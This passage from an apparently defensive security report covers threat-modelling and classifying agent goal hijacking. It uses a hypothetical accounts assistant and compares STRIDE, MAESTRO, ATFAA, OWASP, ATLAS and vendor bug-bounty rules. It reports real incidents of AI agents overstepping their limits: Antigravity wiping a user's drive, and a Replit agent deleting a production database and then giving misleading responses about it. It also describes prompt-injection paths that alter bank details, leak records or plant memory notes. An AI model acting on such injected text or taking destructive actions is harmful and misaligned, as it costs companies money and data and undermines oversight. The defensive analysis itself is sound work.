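Changing the categories can make matters worse. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) changes elevation of privilege to "alignment bypass", which means getting a model past its safety guardrails. That is a jailbreak, which case A doesn't involve. The six original categories each name something that goes wrong, but Bandara and colleagues' extra category, A, names the type of system in which it goes wrong. Cases A and B would both go under category A, although one involves a loss of money and the other a loss of records.

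The critics have a stronger case about finding threats than about sorting them. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied three published methods to the email-and-reports system. The one based on STRIDE missed prompt injection, even though the system read emails and PDFs from customers, while the other two found it. This is a single case, and the gap may be in the ready-made threat lists that came with the STRIDE-based method rather than in the six categories. But some of the firm's developers hadn't thought of the threat themselves, and one called it "a real eye-opener", so a category that could include it would have been of little use to them.

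Another complaint is that analysts using STRIDE can't follow a threat through an agent's memory, planning and tools. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025), a different paper with the same title as Narajala and Narayan's, makes this point about a network-monitoring agent. The complaint is fair, because analysts use STRIDE to examine points on a diagram, and path 4 is a sequence of points spread over several days. They can avoid most of the problem by tracing the paths first and then applying STRIDE to them.

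STRIDE is useful at that stage as a check for gaps. It is the reason path 8 is in the table, since working back from the tools doesn't lead to a harm that comes from the assistant failing to use them. Considering repudiation also shows that if the log records only that the assistant changed a bank account, the dishonest clerk in path 7 can blame an email.

### MAESTRO on one path

Huang's alternative, MAESTRO, lists threats for each of seven layers of an agent system. The analyst breaks the system into these layers, goes through each layer's list, looks for threats that cross layers, assesses the risks, plans mitigations and then watches for new threats.

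Path 4, in which a stranger's email plants a note that takes effect later, crosses most of the layers. The email comes in at layer 7, the agent ecosystem, where the agent deals with people and business applications. The foundation model (layer 1) follows the instruction in the email. The agent framework (layer 3), which is the program around the model, saves the note to a file in layer 2, data operations, without checking where the contents came from. Days later the framework loads the note into a new context, the model acts on it, and the damage appears in layer 7 as a false bank account. Layer 4, the infrastructure that the assistant runs on, works normally throughout.

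The last two layers are the most useful here because the path table has no column for them. Layer 5 is evaluation and observability. The assistant's log would record a saved note, but that is routine and would alert nobody. Layer 6, security and compliance, cuts across the others. The company has no rule requiring anyone to confirm a new account number with the supplier, so nobody breaks a rule when the number changes.

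An analyst who stopped after going through the lists would record path 4 as data tampering in layer 2 and as goal manipulation and tool misuse in layer 7, without seeing that these form a single path. Cross-layer analysis is a separate step in Huang's procedure, and it is the most important step for goal hijacking.

The lists are uneven. Layer 7 alone has 13 threats, including the manipulation of agents' prices, which doesn't apply to the accounts assistant. Prompt injection isn't on any of the seven lists by name and appears only later, as a threat to conversational agents. It can also be hard to decide where a threat belongs. Aviv and colleagues, who used MAESTRO for AP2, had to make their own rules, such as assigning a threat to layer 1 only when it depends on how the model behaves. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025) identifies further gaps in a guide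 based on MAESTRO. One is the confusion that can arise when an agent works from text produced by several other agents with different roles.

### What ATFAA adds

Narajala and Narayan's Advanced Threat Framework for Autonomous AI Agents (ATFAA) lists nine threats in five groups: the agent's reasoning and goals, its memory, its actions, the trust between agents and people, and human oversight. Each threat has a STRIDE category, so a team can add ATFAA to an existing STRIDE analysis. The framework comes with a set of mitigations called SHIELD.

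Its main contribution is to consider how attacks unfold over time. Narajala and Narayan point out that the delay before a poisoned memory takes effect makes it hard for investigators to connect the damage to its cause. They also describe belief loops, in which an agent stores a false conclusion and later treats its own record as evidence. In path 4, the accounts assistant could save a note that a supplier has changed banks and update the supplier's record from that note. On a later check, it would find that the note and the record agree, but only because both came from the same email.

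ATFAA also covers attacks on the people around the agent. An attacker might make the assistant sound certain so that the clerk doesn't open the invoice record in path 3. Or the attacker might swamp the reviewers with trivial items. If forty harmless changes to suppliers' phone numbers came through in a morning, the clerk would be less likely to notice one new bank account.

The framework is mostly theoretical, as Narajala and Narayan acknowledge. They built it from published research and their own analysis, and seven specialists reviewed it, but they did no extensive testing against live systems. Their ratings of each threat's likelihood, impact and difficulty of detection are rough judgements. For example, they rate the difficulty of detecting hijacked reasoning as "severe", which isn't on the scale they define. The threats also overlap, and path 4 involves at least three of them.

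### How a threat model goes wrong

Some threat models cover only the language model. Their diagrams end where the model produces text, and all their threats concern what that text might contain. A reviewer can spot this when the threat model doesn't name the system's tools and the rights behind them. Another sign is that all the proposed defences are filters or better prompts. Published methods can have the same fault. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tried three, and none identified careless handling of the model's output or excessive agency, which means a system has more freedom to act than its task requires.

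Another fault is to treat internal documents as trusted. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) builds on a STRIDE analysis of a healthcare system with eight trust boundaries. The analysis treated flows across a boundary as possible attack paths but assumed that flows inside one were secure "due to mutual trust". For the accounts assistant, that assumption would remove path 5 and the second half of path 4 from the threat model. The reviewer should pick a few internal sources and ask who wrote the text in each field and where they copied it from. If the only answer is that the source is internal, nobody has checked where the text came from.

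A threat model that omits memory has no data store for the agent's notes, and every path in it ends in the session where it began. A reviewer can check for this by asking what remains after a session ends, then looking for an arrow from the agent's output back to its input. Any record that the agent can both write and read is a kind of memory, including its notes and, in case A, the supplier database.

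The last fault is to list attack techniques without their effects. An assessor can't rate entries such as "prompt injection" and "memory poisoning", even if they are all correct, because they don't include a harm to rate. The reviewer can try to finish each entry with "so that the attacker gets...". For the accounts assistant, "indirect prompt injection" would need at least five different endings.

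Even a sound threat model goes out of date as the system changes. In the procurement example that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe, the company reviewed the agent's permissions only at deployment, and other agents later began to rely on its output. Aviv and colleagues found that the threats to AP2 depended on how its parts were arranged. For instance, if the buyer's and the seller's agents share a tool server, an attacker who controls that server can influence both sides of a sale. A reviewer should therefore check whether any tools were added after the date on the threat model.

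### Whether one method finds more threats than another

There is no good evidence that a security team will find more ways to hijack an agent with one of these methods than with another.

Aviv and colleagues came closest to a test. After using MAESTRO to list 48 threats to AP2, they gave a description of the system to STRIDE-GPT, which uses a language model to carry out a STRIDE analysis. The tool found 32 of the 48, at least in part, and none of its 124 suggestions was new. It missed four of the ten threats in which an attacker changes what the agent takes the user to want, the group closest to goal hijacking. Two outside specialists reviewed the 16 threats the tool missed and, after settling one disagreement, accepted them all as real and distinct.

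MAESTRO's apparent win is weak evidence that it is the better method, because the MAESTRO list was also the answer key. STRIDE could have done better only by finding something that the researchers, who knew AP2 well, had missed. They also ran the tool only once for each of five system designs, so the variation between runs is unknown. And the experiment tested software, which may do better or worse than a person using STRIDE.

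*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) compares 16 frameworks against a list of 193 threats to agent systems. OWASP's guidance on agents ranked first, with at least moderate guidance on 65.3% of the threats. ATFAA with SHIELD reached 62.2%, and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, reached 52.8%. Even OWASP's guidance offered direct and specific mitigations for only 14.5% of the threats. These figures measure what the documents contain, so a team might still miss threats that its framework covers or think of others that it doesn't.

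Researchers have tested older methods in experiments with people, mostly on ordinary software, and the differences were small or uncertain. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) describes a controlled experiment on two versions of STRIDE, one that goes through a diagram part by part and one that goes through the interactions between parts. There was no significant difference in how many threats people found or how accurate they were. Mbaka and Tuma (2022) repeated the comparison in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* because earlier results were inconclusive and practitioners had little evidence for choosing a technique. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat validation* (2024) reports that teams that worked through the interactions did better in a replication. It also mentions a comparison in which people found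 more threats with attack trees (diagrams of the ways to reach an attacker's goal) than with misuse cases (short accounts of how someone might abuse a system), but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

A company that already uses STRIDE therefore has no strong reason to switch frameworks for its agents. Its time is probably better spent on the table of who can write what, because a team that omits this information will miss path 5 whichever framework it uses.

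## Telling a security failure from a model quality failure

When the accounts assistant does something wrong, or a tester shows that it can, somebody has to decide whether it is a security failure or a model quality failure, because the decision affects who deals with it. A model quality failure is a wrong, poor or unwanted output that breaches no security property. A security team looks for an attacker, closes the attacker's route and checks what else the attacker reached, while the people who maintain a model collect its bad answers and try to make them rarer.

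### A test in four questions

An assessor can ask these questions in order:

1. Did someone other than the agent's rightful user cause the behaviour?
2. Did that person's influence cross a trust boundary?
3. Did it breach the confidentiality, integrity or availability of somebody else's data or system?
4. Does the result recur often enough to matter?

Three yeses make the finding a security failure, and the question about recurrence decides how much attention it deserves.

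The rightful user is someone using the agent for work they have the authority to do. The dishonest clerk in path 7 of the threat model has a login but not that authority, so the answer to question 1 is yes. A person causes the behaviour only if they sought it or wrote something designed to produce it, so a supplier whose honest email confuses the assistant has not caused it.

Every email crosses a trust boundary when it enters the assistant's context, so question 2 is about the sender's influence. If a supplier asks when an invoice is due and the assistant answers, the supplier gets only what it was entitled to. If a stranger's email makes the assistant change a supplier's record, the stranger has used the company's rights.

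Question 3 removes cases where the behaviour affects only the person who caused it. Suppose a stranger emails the assistant and gets a reply in rhyme. This embarrasses the company, but the stranger has learned nothing confidential and altered nothing.

| Case | Who caused it? | Did their influence cross a trust boundary? | What did it breach? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: changed bank details | A stranger | Yes, it reached the supplier records | Integrity | Security failure |
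| B: records sent out | A stranger | Yes, it reached the invoice records and outgoing email | Confidentiality | Security failure |
| C: false summary | A stranger | Yes, it reached what the clerk relies on | Integrity of the summary, though some would dispute this | Security failure |
| D: misread email | Nobody | No | Nothing, although a record is now wrong | Quality failure |

Case D is less settled than the table suggests. The incident was an accident, but it may have exposed a weakness that someone could use on purpose. The assessor should test this by writing similar emails and checking whether a sender can choose which record the assistant changes. If so, the company has a vulnerability, even though nobody has exploited it yet.

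### How often is often enough?

Variation between runs makes findings about a model hard to confirm. Google runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Brown and Jaycox (2024) explain that staff may be unable to reproduce a behaviour even from a well-written report with a video. Staff then can't tell whether they are doing something wrong, the report is mistaken, or the behaviour just happens about once in a hundred tries.

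Suppose a hostile email works once in a hundred tries. A tester who sends it ten times has about a 10% chance of seeing it work, and needs about 300 tries for a 95% chance. An attacker who sends it a hundred times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. They may not be, and somebody may notice a hundred strange emails. But a low success rate offers little protection when anyone can email the mailbox for free and one success is worth $8,000.

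The threshold therefore depends on how easily an attacker can try again, and it applies only to findings from tests. If the logs show that a stranger's email changed a bank account, the company has had a security incident, even if nobody can reproduce it.

### The Antigravity deletion

In November 2025, Google's coding agent, Antigravity, deleted everything on a user's D drive. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) reports that the user wanted a program to sort his photographs by rating. The agent tried to clear the project's cache, a store of temporary files, but ran the delete command on the whole drive. The command bypassed the Recycle Bin, and the user couldn't recover the files, although he had most of them on another drive.

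This is a quality failure by the test, because no outsider caused it. The user had asked for help with his own project, and his agent made a mistake with the permissions he had given it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433* (2026) classifies it similarly, under lack of capability or robustness, and marks it as unintentional. Losing a whole drive may well be worse than losing $8,000, but the amount of harm doesn't determine the kind of failure.

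Tassos M had turned on Turbo mode, which lets the agent run commands without asking. He accepted some blame but argued that the maker shares responsibility if a tool can issue a catastrophic command with no guardrails. Google told The Register that it was investigating.

A security team should still take an interest in a case like this, because an agent that can wipe a drive by mistake can also wipe it for an attacker. OWASP's list of agent risks includes a category for rogue agents. Confining the agent to the project folder, or making it ask before deleting anything outside that folder, would limit the damage either way.

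Researchers reported real attacks on Antigravity in the same week. Willison discussed a way to steal data, including passwords and keys, through the product, which Google had marked as intended behaviour when it was reported. He added that Google's bug bounty page listed data theft and code execution through prompt injection as known issues, which made them ineligible for rewards. These attacks pass the first three questions easily. Google excluded them because it already knew about them and was working on them, so a rejected bounty report is poor evidence that a finding was only a bad answer.

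### How vendors draw the line

Microsoft's bug bar, its published severity guide for flaws in AI systems, rates a prompt injection by its effect. The top two ratings are for attacks that steal another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf. These attacks are Critical if the victim doesn't have to do anything and Important if the victim has to do something, such as click a link. Cases A and B would probably be Critical, even though the clerk has to ask the assistant to deal with the mail. EchoLeak similarly required an employee to ask Copilot a question, and security specialists still called it a zero-click attack.

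Microsoft assesses reports of offensive, misleading or otherwise harmful content separately. It decides only whether they are in scope for investigation and doesn't rate their severity. It also doesn't count the extraction of a system prompt as a vulnerability.

Google's AI bug bounty evidently pays for what a prompt injection achieves, so an injection that only makes the model produce odd text earns nothing. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* describes two that qualify, one that makes Google Home unlock a door and one that summarises someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker. This distinction helps to explain why press accounts of the rules look contradictory. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are out of scope, while TechRadar's *Google launches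 AI bug bounties* includes prompt injections among the flaws that Google covers.

The highest base reward is $20,000, for changing a victim's account or data in a flagship product such as Gmail. Stealing sensitive data from the same product earns up to $15,000. On that scale, case A ranks a little above case B. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* says that the person reporting a flaw must verify it and show a clear threat in plain language.

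OpenAI has separate bounty programmes for security and safety, and hijacked agents come under safety. The rules OpenAI (2026) announced in March cover an attacker's text that reliably hijacks a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. The behaviour must be reproducible at least half the time. That threshold is reasonable for keeping a bounty programme manageable, but a company assessing its own agent should use a much lower one, as the example of the hundred emails shows.

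The same programme accepts reports of other potentially harmful actions by OpenAI's agents if they show plausible and material harm. This wording doesn't mention an attacker, so a deletion like Antigravity's might qualify. OpenAI created the programme partly for problems that fall short of a security vulnerability, and its staff can move reports between this programme and the security one. Jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI sometimes runs private programmes for particular kinds.

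Anthropic limits its main bug bounty to flaws in its infrastructure and code. The policy it published in May 2026 excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, and asks people to email those to a separate address. It doesn't mention prompt injection by name, but a hijacking would presumably qualify only if it involved a software fault, such as a way around the prompt where Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks permission to run a command. Anthropic accepts such reports but warns that many will duplicate problems it is already fixing. Its separate *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* refers conventional technical flaws back to the security team.

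Anthropic also holds users responsible for some of what they allow the agent to do. In one mode, Claude Code can edit any file in the current folder without asking, and other software may then run the edited files. Anthropic doesn't consider this a vulnerability, because the user chose the mode. Google could make the same argument about Turbo mode, but it is weaker when an outsider's text prompts the edit, because the user didn't agree to that.

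A bounty's scope reflects what a company wants to pay for, and it can leave out clear security failures. Anthropic's bounty excludes compromises involving an insider, which would rule out the dishonest clerk, and denial of service, which would rule out the email that traps the assistant in an endless task. 0DIN, another AI bug bounty, rejects attacks in which the victim has to paste a prompt into the agent. An assessor can use the vendors' reasoning about effects but shouldn't treat their exclusions as a definition of security.

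### The dispute over manipulated output

Changing a bank account is clearly a security matter. Case C is less clear, because the attacker changes only what the assistant tells the clerk. *The Rise of Agentic App Violations* (Hall, 2026) sorts agent flaws into unauthorised reads, writes and executions. Case A is a write and case B is a read, but case C fits none of these categories. The assistant had permission to read the invoices, changed no record and ran no forbidden command.

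The practical argument for leaving such cases out is that content faults can't be fixed with a discrete patch. A developer can fix a missing permission check in an afternoon, but making a model less likely to produce a certain kind of false statement usually means more training. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, explain that this is why Google wants content complaints to come through the feedback buttons in its products. The buttons record details, such as the model version, that the safety teams need for long-term training across the whole model. Similarly, OpenAI may reward reports outside its listed categories if they show a direct path to harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

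Brown and Jaycox point out that a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks and that it is hard to decide whether two of them are the same. This matters to a programme that pays only the first person to report each flaw. They add that a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, so its effect on anyone else is hard to assess.

In its first year, Google's bug bounty program for generative AI received over 140 reports, and about one in six led a product team to make a change. That is close to the rate for Google's bounties in general, so there is no sign that AI reports overwhelmed staff. But Google didn't pay for jailbreaks, which were out of scope, and this probably kept many people from reporting them. We can't tell from these figures what would happen if Google paid for reports of every false or offensive answer.

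These arguments are convincing for jailbreaks and ordinary mistakes, but weaker for case C. The clerk is a victim, not the attacker, so the point about the user's own session doesn't apply. The lack of a patch doesn't separate case C from case A, since developers can't fully fix prompt injection in either. In case A they can limit its effects, for example by requiring approval for new bank details. In case C they could similarly have the program copy the overdue sums straight from the invoice records, leaving the model to write only the text around them. This would protect these figures, though not every kind of summary.

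The argument for including case C is that people act on what an agent tells them. A clerk who sees a sum that is too low may pay too little, and the company may owe a late fee or lose the supplier. If a second agent reads the summary and schedules the payments, the loss can happen before anyone can question the figure. AIVSS, OWASP's scoring system for agents, includes an example about inaccurate results.

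Vendors have accepted versions of this argument. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, the post that introduced the bug bar, puts a manipulated response out of scope if only the attacker sees it. Severity rises if other users see the response or if someone uses it to make decisions that affect them. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which covered AI products until October 2025, accepted injections into any tool whose response feeds decisions directly affecting victims. They excluded false answers in a user's own session. Case C would have qualified under those rules, but it is harder to place among the attacks that SecurityWeek lists for the newer programme, which mostly involve changed accounts, stolen data or lasting manipulation.

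The older Google rule is the better guide for an assessor. It excludes the hallucinations and jailbreaks that would fill a security team's queue, but keeps cases where an outsider corrupts information that someone else relies on. The assessor still needs evidence of manipulation, because a false summary looks the same whether an attacker or an ordinary error produced it. Microsoft's post similarly requires anyone reporting altered inputs that fool a model to show that a particular change to a valid input consistently produces the error and has a security impact.

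For case C, the assessor can run the same request repeatedly, with and without the hostile email. If the figure is right in nearly every run without the email and often wrong with it, the email is the likely cause.

### When a flaw gets a CVE identifier

A CVE identifier is a public reference number for a vulnerability, which lets suppliers, customers and researchers confirm they are discussing the same flaw. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*, the bodies that issue these numbers include software suppliers, open-source projects, researchers and bug bounty providers. A flaw generally qualifies if it is in a product that other people use and someone can exploit it to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability.

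The CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules 4.2.0* set out two stages, first determining whether something is a vulnerability and then assigning it a number, and include a procedure for disputes. We Speak CVE's *Expected Impact of the CNA Rules 4.0*, a podcast with members of the programme's board, describes number assignment as technology neutral and gives AI as one example. A flaw in an agent therefore needs no special category. If a software company sold the accounts assistant to many customers, the flaw behind case A would be a good candidate for a CVE number, but the misreading in case D would not be unless a tester found a way to produce it on purpose.

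The rules leave room for judgement, and people in the CVE Program want more guidance. Its *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* record a discussion of the need to distinguish vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits, and of work with other groups on assigning CVE numbers for AI.

In this vocabulary, a weakness is a type of mistake that can lead to vulnerabilities in many products. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, maintains a list of them, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). One entry, *CWE-1427*, covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish users' input from the developer's directives. The consequences depend entirely on what the model is connected to and range from offensive language to an attacker running code on the machine, so readers can tell very little about a flaw's severity from the label.

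CWE-1427 may not be the right class for case A. MITRE warns that indirect injection, where the prompt includes third-party material the product shouldn't have trusted, may have a different root cause, and so may jailbreaking. A neighbouring class, CWE-1426, covers products that don't properly check a model's output against their security, content or privacy policy. It fits the accounts assistant quite well, since the program changes a bank account without checking where the number came from. But it would fit case D just as well, so finding the right weakness class doesn't establish that an attack took place.

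Suppliers and researchers apply the class unevenly. CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, listed 32 vulnerabilities under CWE-1427 in early December 2026. One is a clear case of goal hijacking in a tool that connects coding agents to Vikunja, a task manager. A project member could put instructions in a project's title, which the tool pasted into the agent's authoritative instructions, and the agent could then run commands on a developer's machine. An older CIRCL record describes how an attacker could use prompt injection to read a private problem report on GitLab, a site for storing and managing code.

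In another of the 32 records, users could get the chat assistant in a product called REMS to reveal its system prompt. Microsoft wouldn't consider that a vulnerability in its own services. A flaw in IBM's operating system IBM i also appears under CWE-1427, but this looks like a filing error, because the description concerns how the system calls a software library and doesn't mention a language model. Anyone who counts CWE-1427 records to estimate how common agent hijacking is will therefore include some that aren't hijacking and miss indirect injections filed under another class.

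### What each mistake costs

Suppose the company files case A as a bad answer. Somebody corrects the supplier's record, sends a complaint to the assistant's maker and perhaps adds a line to the system prompt about being careful with bank details. The hostile email is still in the mailbox, where the assistant may read it again. Nobody checks whether other suppliers' details have changed, or asks the bank to stop a payment that has already gone out. If the flaw is in a product that other companies use, they get no warning. The company also leaves the incident out when it later estimates how often such attacks happen.

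The opposite mistake wastes effort and can harm innocent people. If the company classifies case D as an attack, investigators look for a fraudster who doesn't exist, and the company may block an honest supplier. Staff may then tighten the email filter, which won't stop the assistant from confusing two accounts. *CRITICAL BUG*, a user's report on a Google forum, describes a second Antigravity deletion, which wiped a whole drive in July 2026, as a "security failure" of the highest priority. But according to the report, the deletion happened during routine development work, so a team that searched for an intruder would be slow to find the more likely problem, that the agent could delete far more than its task required.

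Treating an attack as a model error is usually more expensive than the reverse, because an attacker who has succeeded once can try again for more money. The security team should therefore handle any unexplained change to a bank account until someone has examined what the assistant read. This needn't take long if the company keeps the right evidence. Staff should save the emails, notes and tool call log from that session before anyone corrects the record, because cleaning up can destroy the only evidence that distinguishes case A from case D.

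## Placing goal hijacking in security risk frameworks

Once a company has decided that case A is a security failure, it needs to record the threat so that its security staff can compare it with ransomware, stolen laptops and other risks. Two kinds of published framework can help. A process framework sets out how to run a risk assessment, from deciding its scope to acting on the result. A category list supplies agreed names for threats, so that companies can tell when they are discussing the same one. Most companies will want both, because they need the list to know what to look for and the process to work out whether a listed threat matters to them.

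### Three process frameworks

ISO/IEC 27005, whose current edition dates from 2022, gives international guidance on managing information security risks. Under the standard, an organisation sets the scope and its criteria for accepting risk, identifies the risks, analyses them, compares the results with the criteria and decides what to do. Each risk has an owner, who is accountable for it and has the authority to manage it.

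An organisation would identify goal hijacking as a risk at the identification step, which it can approach in two ways. The event-based approach starts from who might want to harm the organisation and what they want. For the accounts assistant, that could be a fraudster who wants a payment and can write to the mailbox. The asset-based approach starts from whatever is worth protecting, such as the supplier records, and looks for threats and weaknesses affecting it. An analyst can find case A with either approach, but it is easier to miss with the asset-based one. The analyst could check who has a login to the supplier database and find nothing wrong, without considering that the assistant also has a login and can be influenced by emails from strangers.

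NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, or SP 800-30, was last revised in 2012. It has four steps: prepare, conduct the assessment, communicate the results and keep the assessment up to date. In the second step, the assessor identifies threat sources, the events they could cause, the vulnerabilities involved, and any "predisposing conditions" that make harm more or less likely once an event has begun. In case A, the event is an email that gets bank details changed, and a predisposing condition is that the program runs every tool from a single account. The guide predates language-model agents, so its sample threat events don't include prompt injection.

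SP 800-30 also covers human error, failures of equipment and software, and natural disasters. Case D, in which the assistant misreads an honest email, therefore belongs in the same assessment, even though it is a software failure and not a security failure.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is voluntary and has four functions. Govern covers policies and responsibilities, Map covers the system's purpose, setting and risks, Measure covers testing, and Manage covers setting priorities and acting on them. Goal hijacking first appears under Map. OWASP links AIVSS, its scoring system for agents, to three of these functions. The AIVSS list of risks supports Map, the scores are one input to Measure, and the results help a company decide under Manage whether to keep an agent, limit its features or stop using it. NIST's framework also covers matters such as fairness, privacy and reliability,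 so it has a place for case A, but it gives much less detail about attackers than SP 800-30 does.

The three frameworks require much of the same information, so a company can use one well-kept record of each risk for all of them instead of running three assessments.

### Goal hijacking as ordinary cyber security

In their May 2026 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to handle the security of AI, including agents, within their existing cyber security frameworks. They argue that AI systems are fundamentally IT systems, which run on ordinary hardware and software, communicate over networks and face many of the same threats. As companies build AI into more of their work, the distinction between AI risks and other security risks is disappearing.

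Case A supports this view. The injection is new, but fraudsters were sending accounts departments false changes of bank details long before language models existed. A specialist AI team might understand the injection well and still not think to phone the supplier to confirm the new account number.

The agencies acknowledge that governance designed for people doesn't always suit agents, that security tools for agents have gaps, and that the relevant standards are immature. Goal hijacking doesn't fit into just one of their five groups of risk (privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability) either. They discuss prompt injection under behaviour and the confused deputy under privilege, and case A involves both.

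Bhavsar, Branconier and Lacey, in *OWASP ASI01*, report that several banks now treat controls on agents as a separate category from controls on language models, with their own requirements documents and budgets. All three work for Galileo, which sells such controls, so they have a commercial interest in the trend. Even with this separation, the banks could keep both kinds of control within cyber security.

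Standards bodies have been slower to address agent security than the people writing category lists. In August 2025, NIST proposed sets of security controls for several uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. In 2026 it asked the public for information about securing agents, and *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* is one of the replies. ISO's general guidance on managing AI risk, ISO/IEC 23894, dates from 2023 and isn't specific to agents. An assessor who needs detail about goal hijacking itself will usually have to turn to a category list.

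### OWASP's Agent Goal Hijack

The best-known list is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP published in December 2025 with help from more than 100 contributors. Its first entry is Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01). ASI stands for the Agentic Security Initiative, the OWASP group behind the list.

Sotiropoulos, who chaired the work, describes ASI01 as an agent being "steered toward someone else's objectives". TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises the published definition slightly more broadly, as malicious content that alters an agent's objectives or decision path. Bhavsar and colleagues count seven variants in OWASP's material. One easily overlooked variant is a recurring prompt, such as a repeating calendar invitation, that shifts the agent's priorities a little each time while staying within its declared policies.

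Three other entries are similar enough to goal hijacking to be confused with it. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario) gives a real incident or demonstration for each of the four.

| Entry | What goes wrong | OWASP's example | In the accounts assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker changes what the agent is trying to do | EchoLeak | Cases A and B |
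| ASI02, Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way | Amazon Q | The change of bank details in case A |
| ASI06, Memory and Context Poisoning | False information in memory or context steers later behaviour | An attack on Gemini's long-term memory | The planted note in path 4 |
| ASI10, Rogue Agents | The agent departs from its purpose and acts as an insider threat | A Replit agent that deleted a production database | The assistant deletes suppliers on its own initiative |

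The boundary with tool misuse is the hardest to draw. According to Bhavsar and colleagues, if a hijacked agent then misuses a tool, the harm falls under ASI02, which would put case A in both categories. Tool misuse can also happen without a hijacking. In one of Sotiropoulos's examples, a tool accepts commands such as "clean out old items", and an attacker's input tricks the agent into treating valid records as old and deleting them. The agent is still trying to clear out old records but is wrong about which ones are old.

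Case A could look similar if the email contained no instruction and only claimed that the supplier had changed banks. If the assistant's objective is only to "keep the records current", it is still pursuing that objective, and an attacker has deceived it. If the company has specified that bank details may change only when the supplier asks, the assistant has departed from its objective, and ASI01 fits. The right category can therefore depend on whether the company specified such limits.

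ASI06 covers lasting corruption. Bhavsar and colleagues place one of their examples on the boundary between ASI06 and ASI01. A supplier hides an instruction in a product description that makes a shop's assistant tell customers that competing products have been recalled. The supplier has poisoned a document store, but has also made the assistant serve the supplier instead of customers. Path 5, in which a supplier's wording on an invoice reaches the model, raises the same question of which category applies.

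Bhavsar and colleagues reserve ASI10, the category for rogue agents, for agents that drift from their intended behaviour without an attacker driving the change. Sotiropoulos's account is broader and includes repeated injections and compromised components among the causes. His main example still fits the narrower definition, since no outsider was involved when the Replit agent invented a maintenance task, deleted the database and then gave misleading responses about it. An assessor would do well to use the narrower definition, because otherwise any agent hijacked for long enough could count as rogue.

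A category of this kind, like a CWE class, can't establish that an attack took place. For example, AIVSS lists a scenario under tool misuse in which an agent interprets "clear cache" as an order to delete the root directory. The scenario applies whether the agent misunderstood an instruction or an attacker manipulated the agent.

### Matching entries in other lists

OWASP also publishes a Top 10 for applications that use language models, whether or not they are agents. In the 2025 edition, prompt injection was LLM01 and excessive agency was LLM06. The 2026 edition still includes prompt injection, but excessive agency is now LLM03 (Meiri, 2026, *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*). LLM03 meant supply chain flaws in 2025, so a record that gives the number without the year could mislead readers.

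The entries for prompt injection and excessive agency both apply to case A, though neither means the same as ASI01. The attacker's text takes effect through prompt injection, and the assistant could do so much in response because it had excessive agency.

MITRE ATLAS, by contrast, catalogues attackers' tactics, meaning their immediate aims, and the techniques they use to achieve them. It is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue for conventional hacking. Case A starts with indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001 in ATLAS) and continues with the use of the agent's own tools. ATLAS therefore represents goal hijacking as a sequence of techniques, which helps a security team decide what to look for in its logs but leaves out the consequences, such as the $8,000 in Case A.

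### A taxonomy with several dimensions

The taxonomy that Baek and colleagues published in September 2026 avoids having to choose one label. They describe each threat as

T = ⟨S, B, P, A⟩

where the letters stand for surfaces, boundaries, security properties and the agent architectures that researchers have tested. Any of the four can have several values. The surfaces include the agent's goal and state, its reasoning and planning, its memory and its tools. The architectures range from a single agent to several kinds of multi-agent system.

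Case A could have these values:

- **S:** goal and state; reasoning and planning; action and tools
- **B:** agent to environment, where the email comes in; agent to tool, where the change goes out
- **P:** goal integrity; action and authorisation integrity, which means that the agent's actions comply with the authority it has been given
- **A:** single agent

Baek and colleagues compare three experiments that show why one dimension isn't enough. AgentDojo and AiTM both attack an agent's reasoning, but the hostile text arrives through tool outputs in AgentDojo and through messages between agents in AiTM. MAMA also uses the boundary between agents, but it measures leaks of personal data, while AiTM measures changes in behaviour. Sorting only by surface would group AgentDojo with AiTM, and sorting only by boundary would group AiTM with MAMA.

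The last dimension shows which architectures researchers have tried an attack on. If an architecture is missing, no one has reported testing the attack on it, but it may still be vulnerable. Of the 22 experimental studies that Baek and colleagues examined closely, 16 used single agents. They chose only studies that had released code, data or similar material, so the balance in the wider literature may differ.

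The scheme is rather cumbersome for everyday use, because it has 32 threat families and few accounts departments will want to read a four-part description of each. It works better as a set of fields in a record than as a name for the threat.

### Counting case A once

OWASP's ten categories include both causes and effects, so a single attack can match several. The one email in Case A could match four. The attack is both goal hijacking and tool misuse. It could also come under ASI03, identity and privilege abuse, because the assistant acts as a confused deputy, and under ASI06, because the assistant later treats the false account number as fact.

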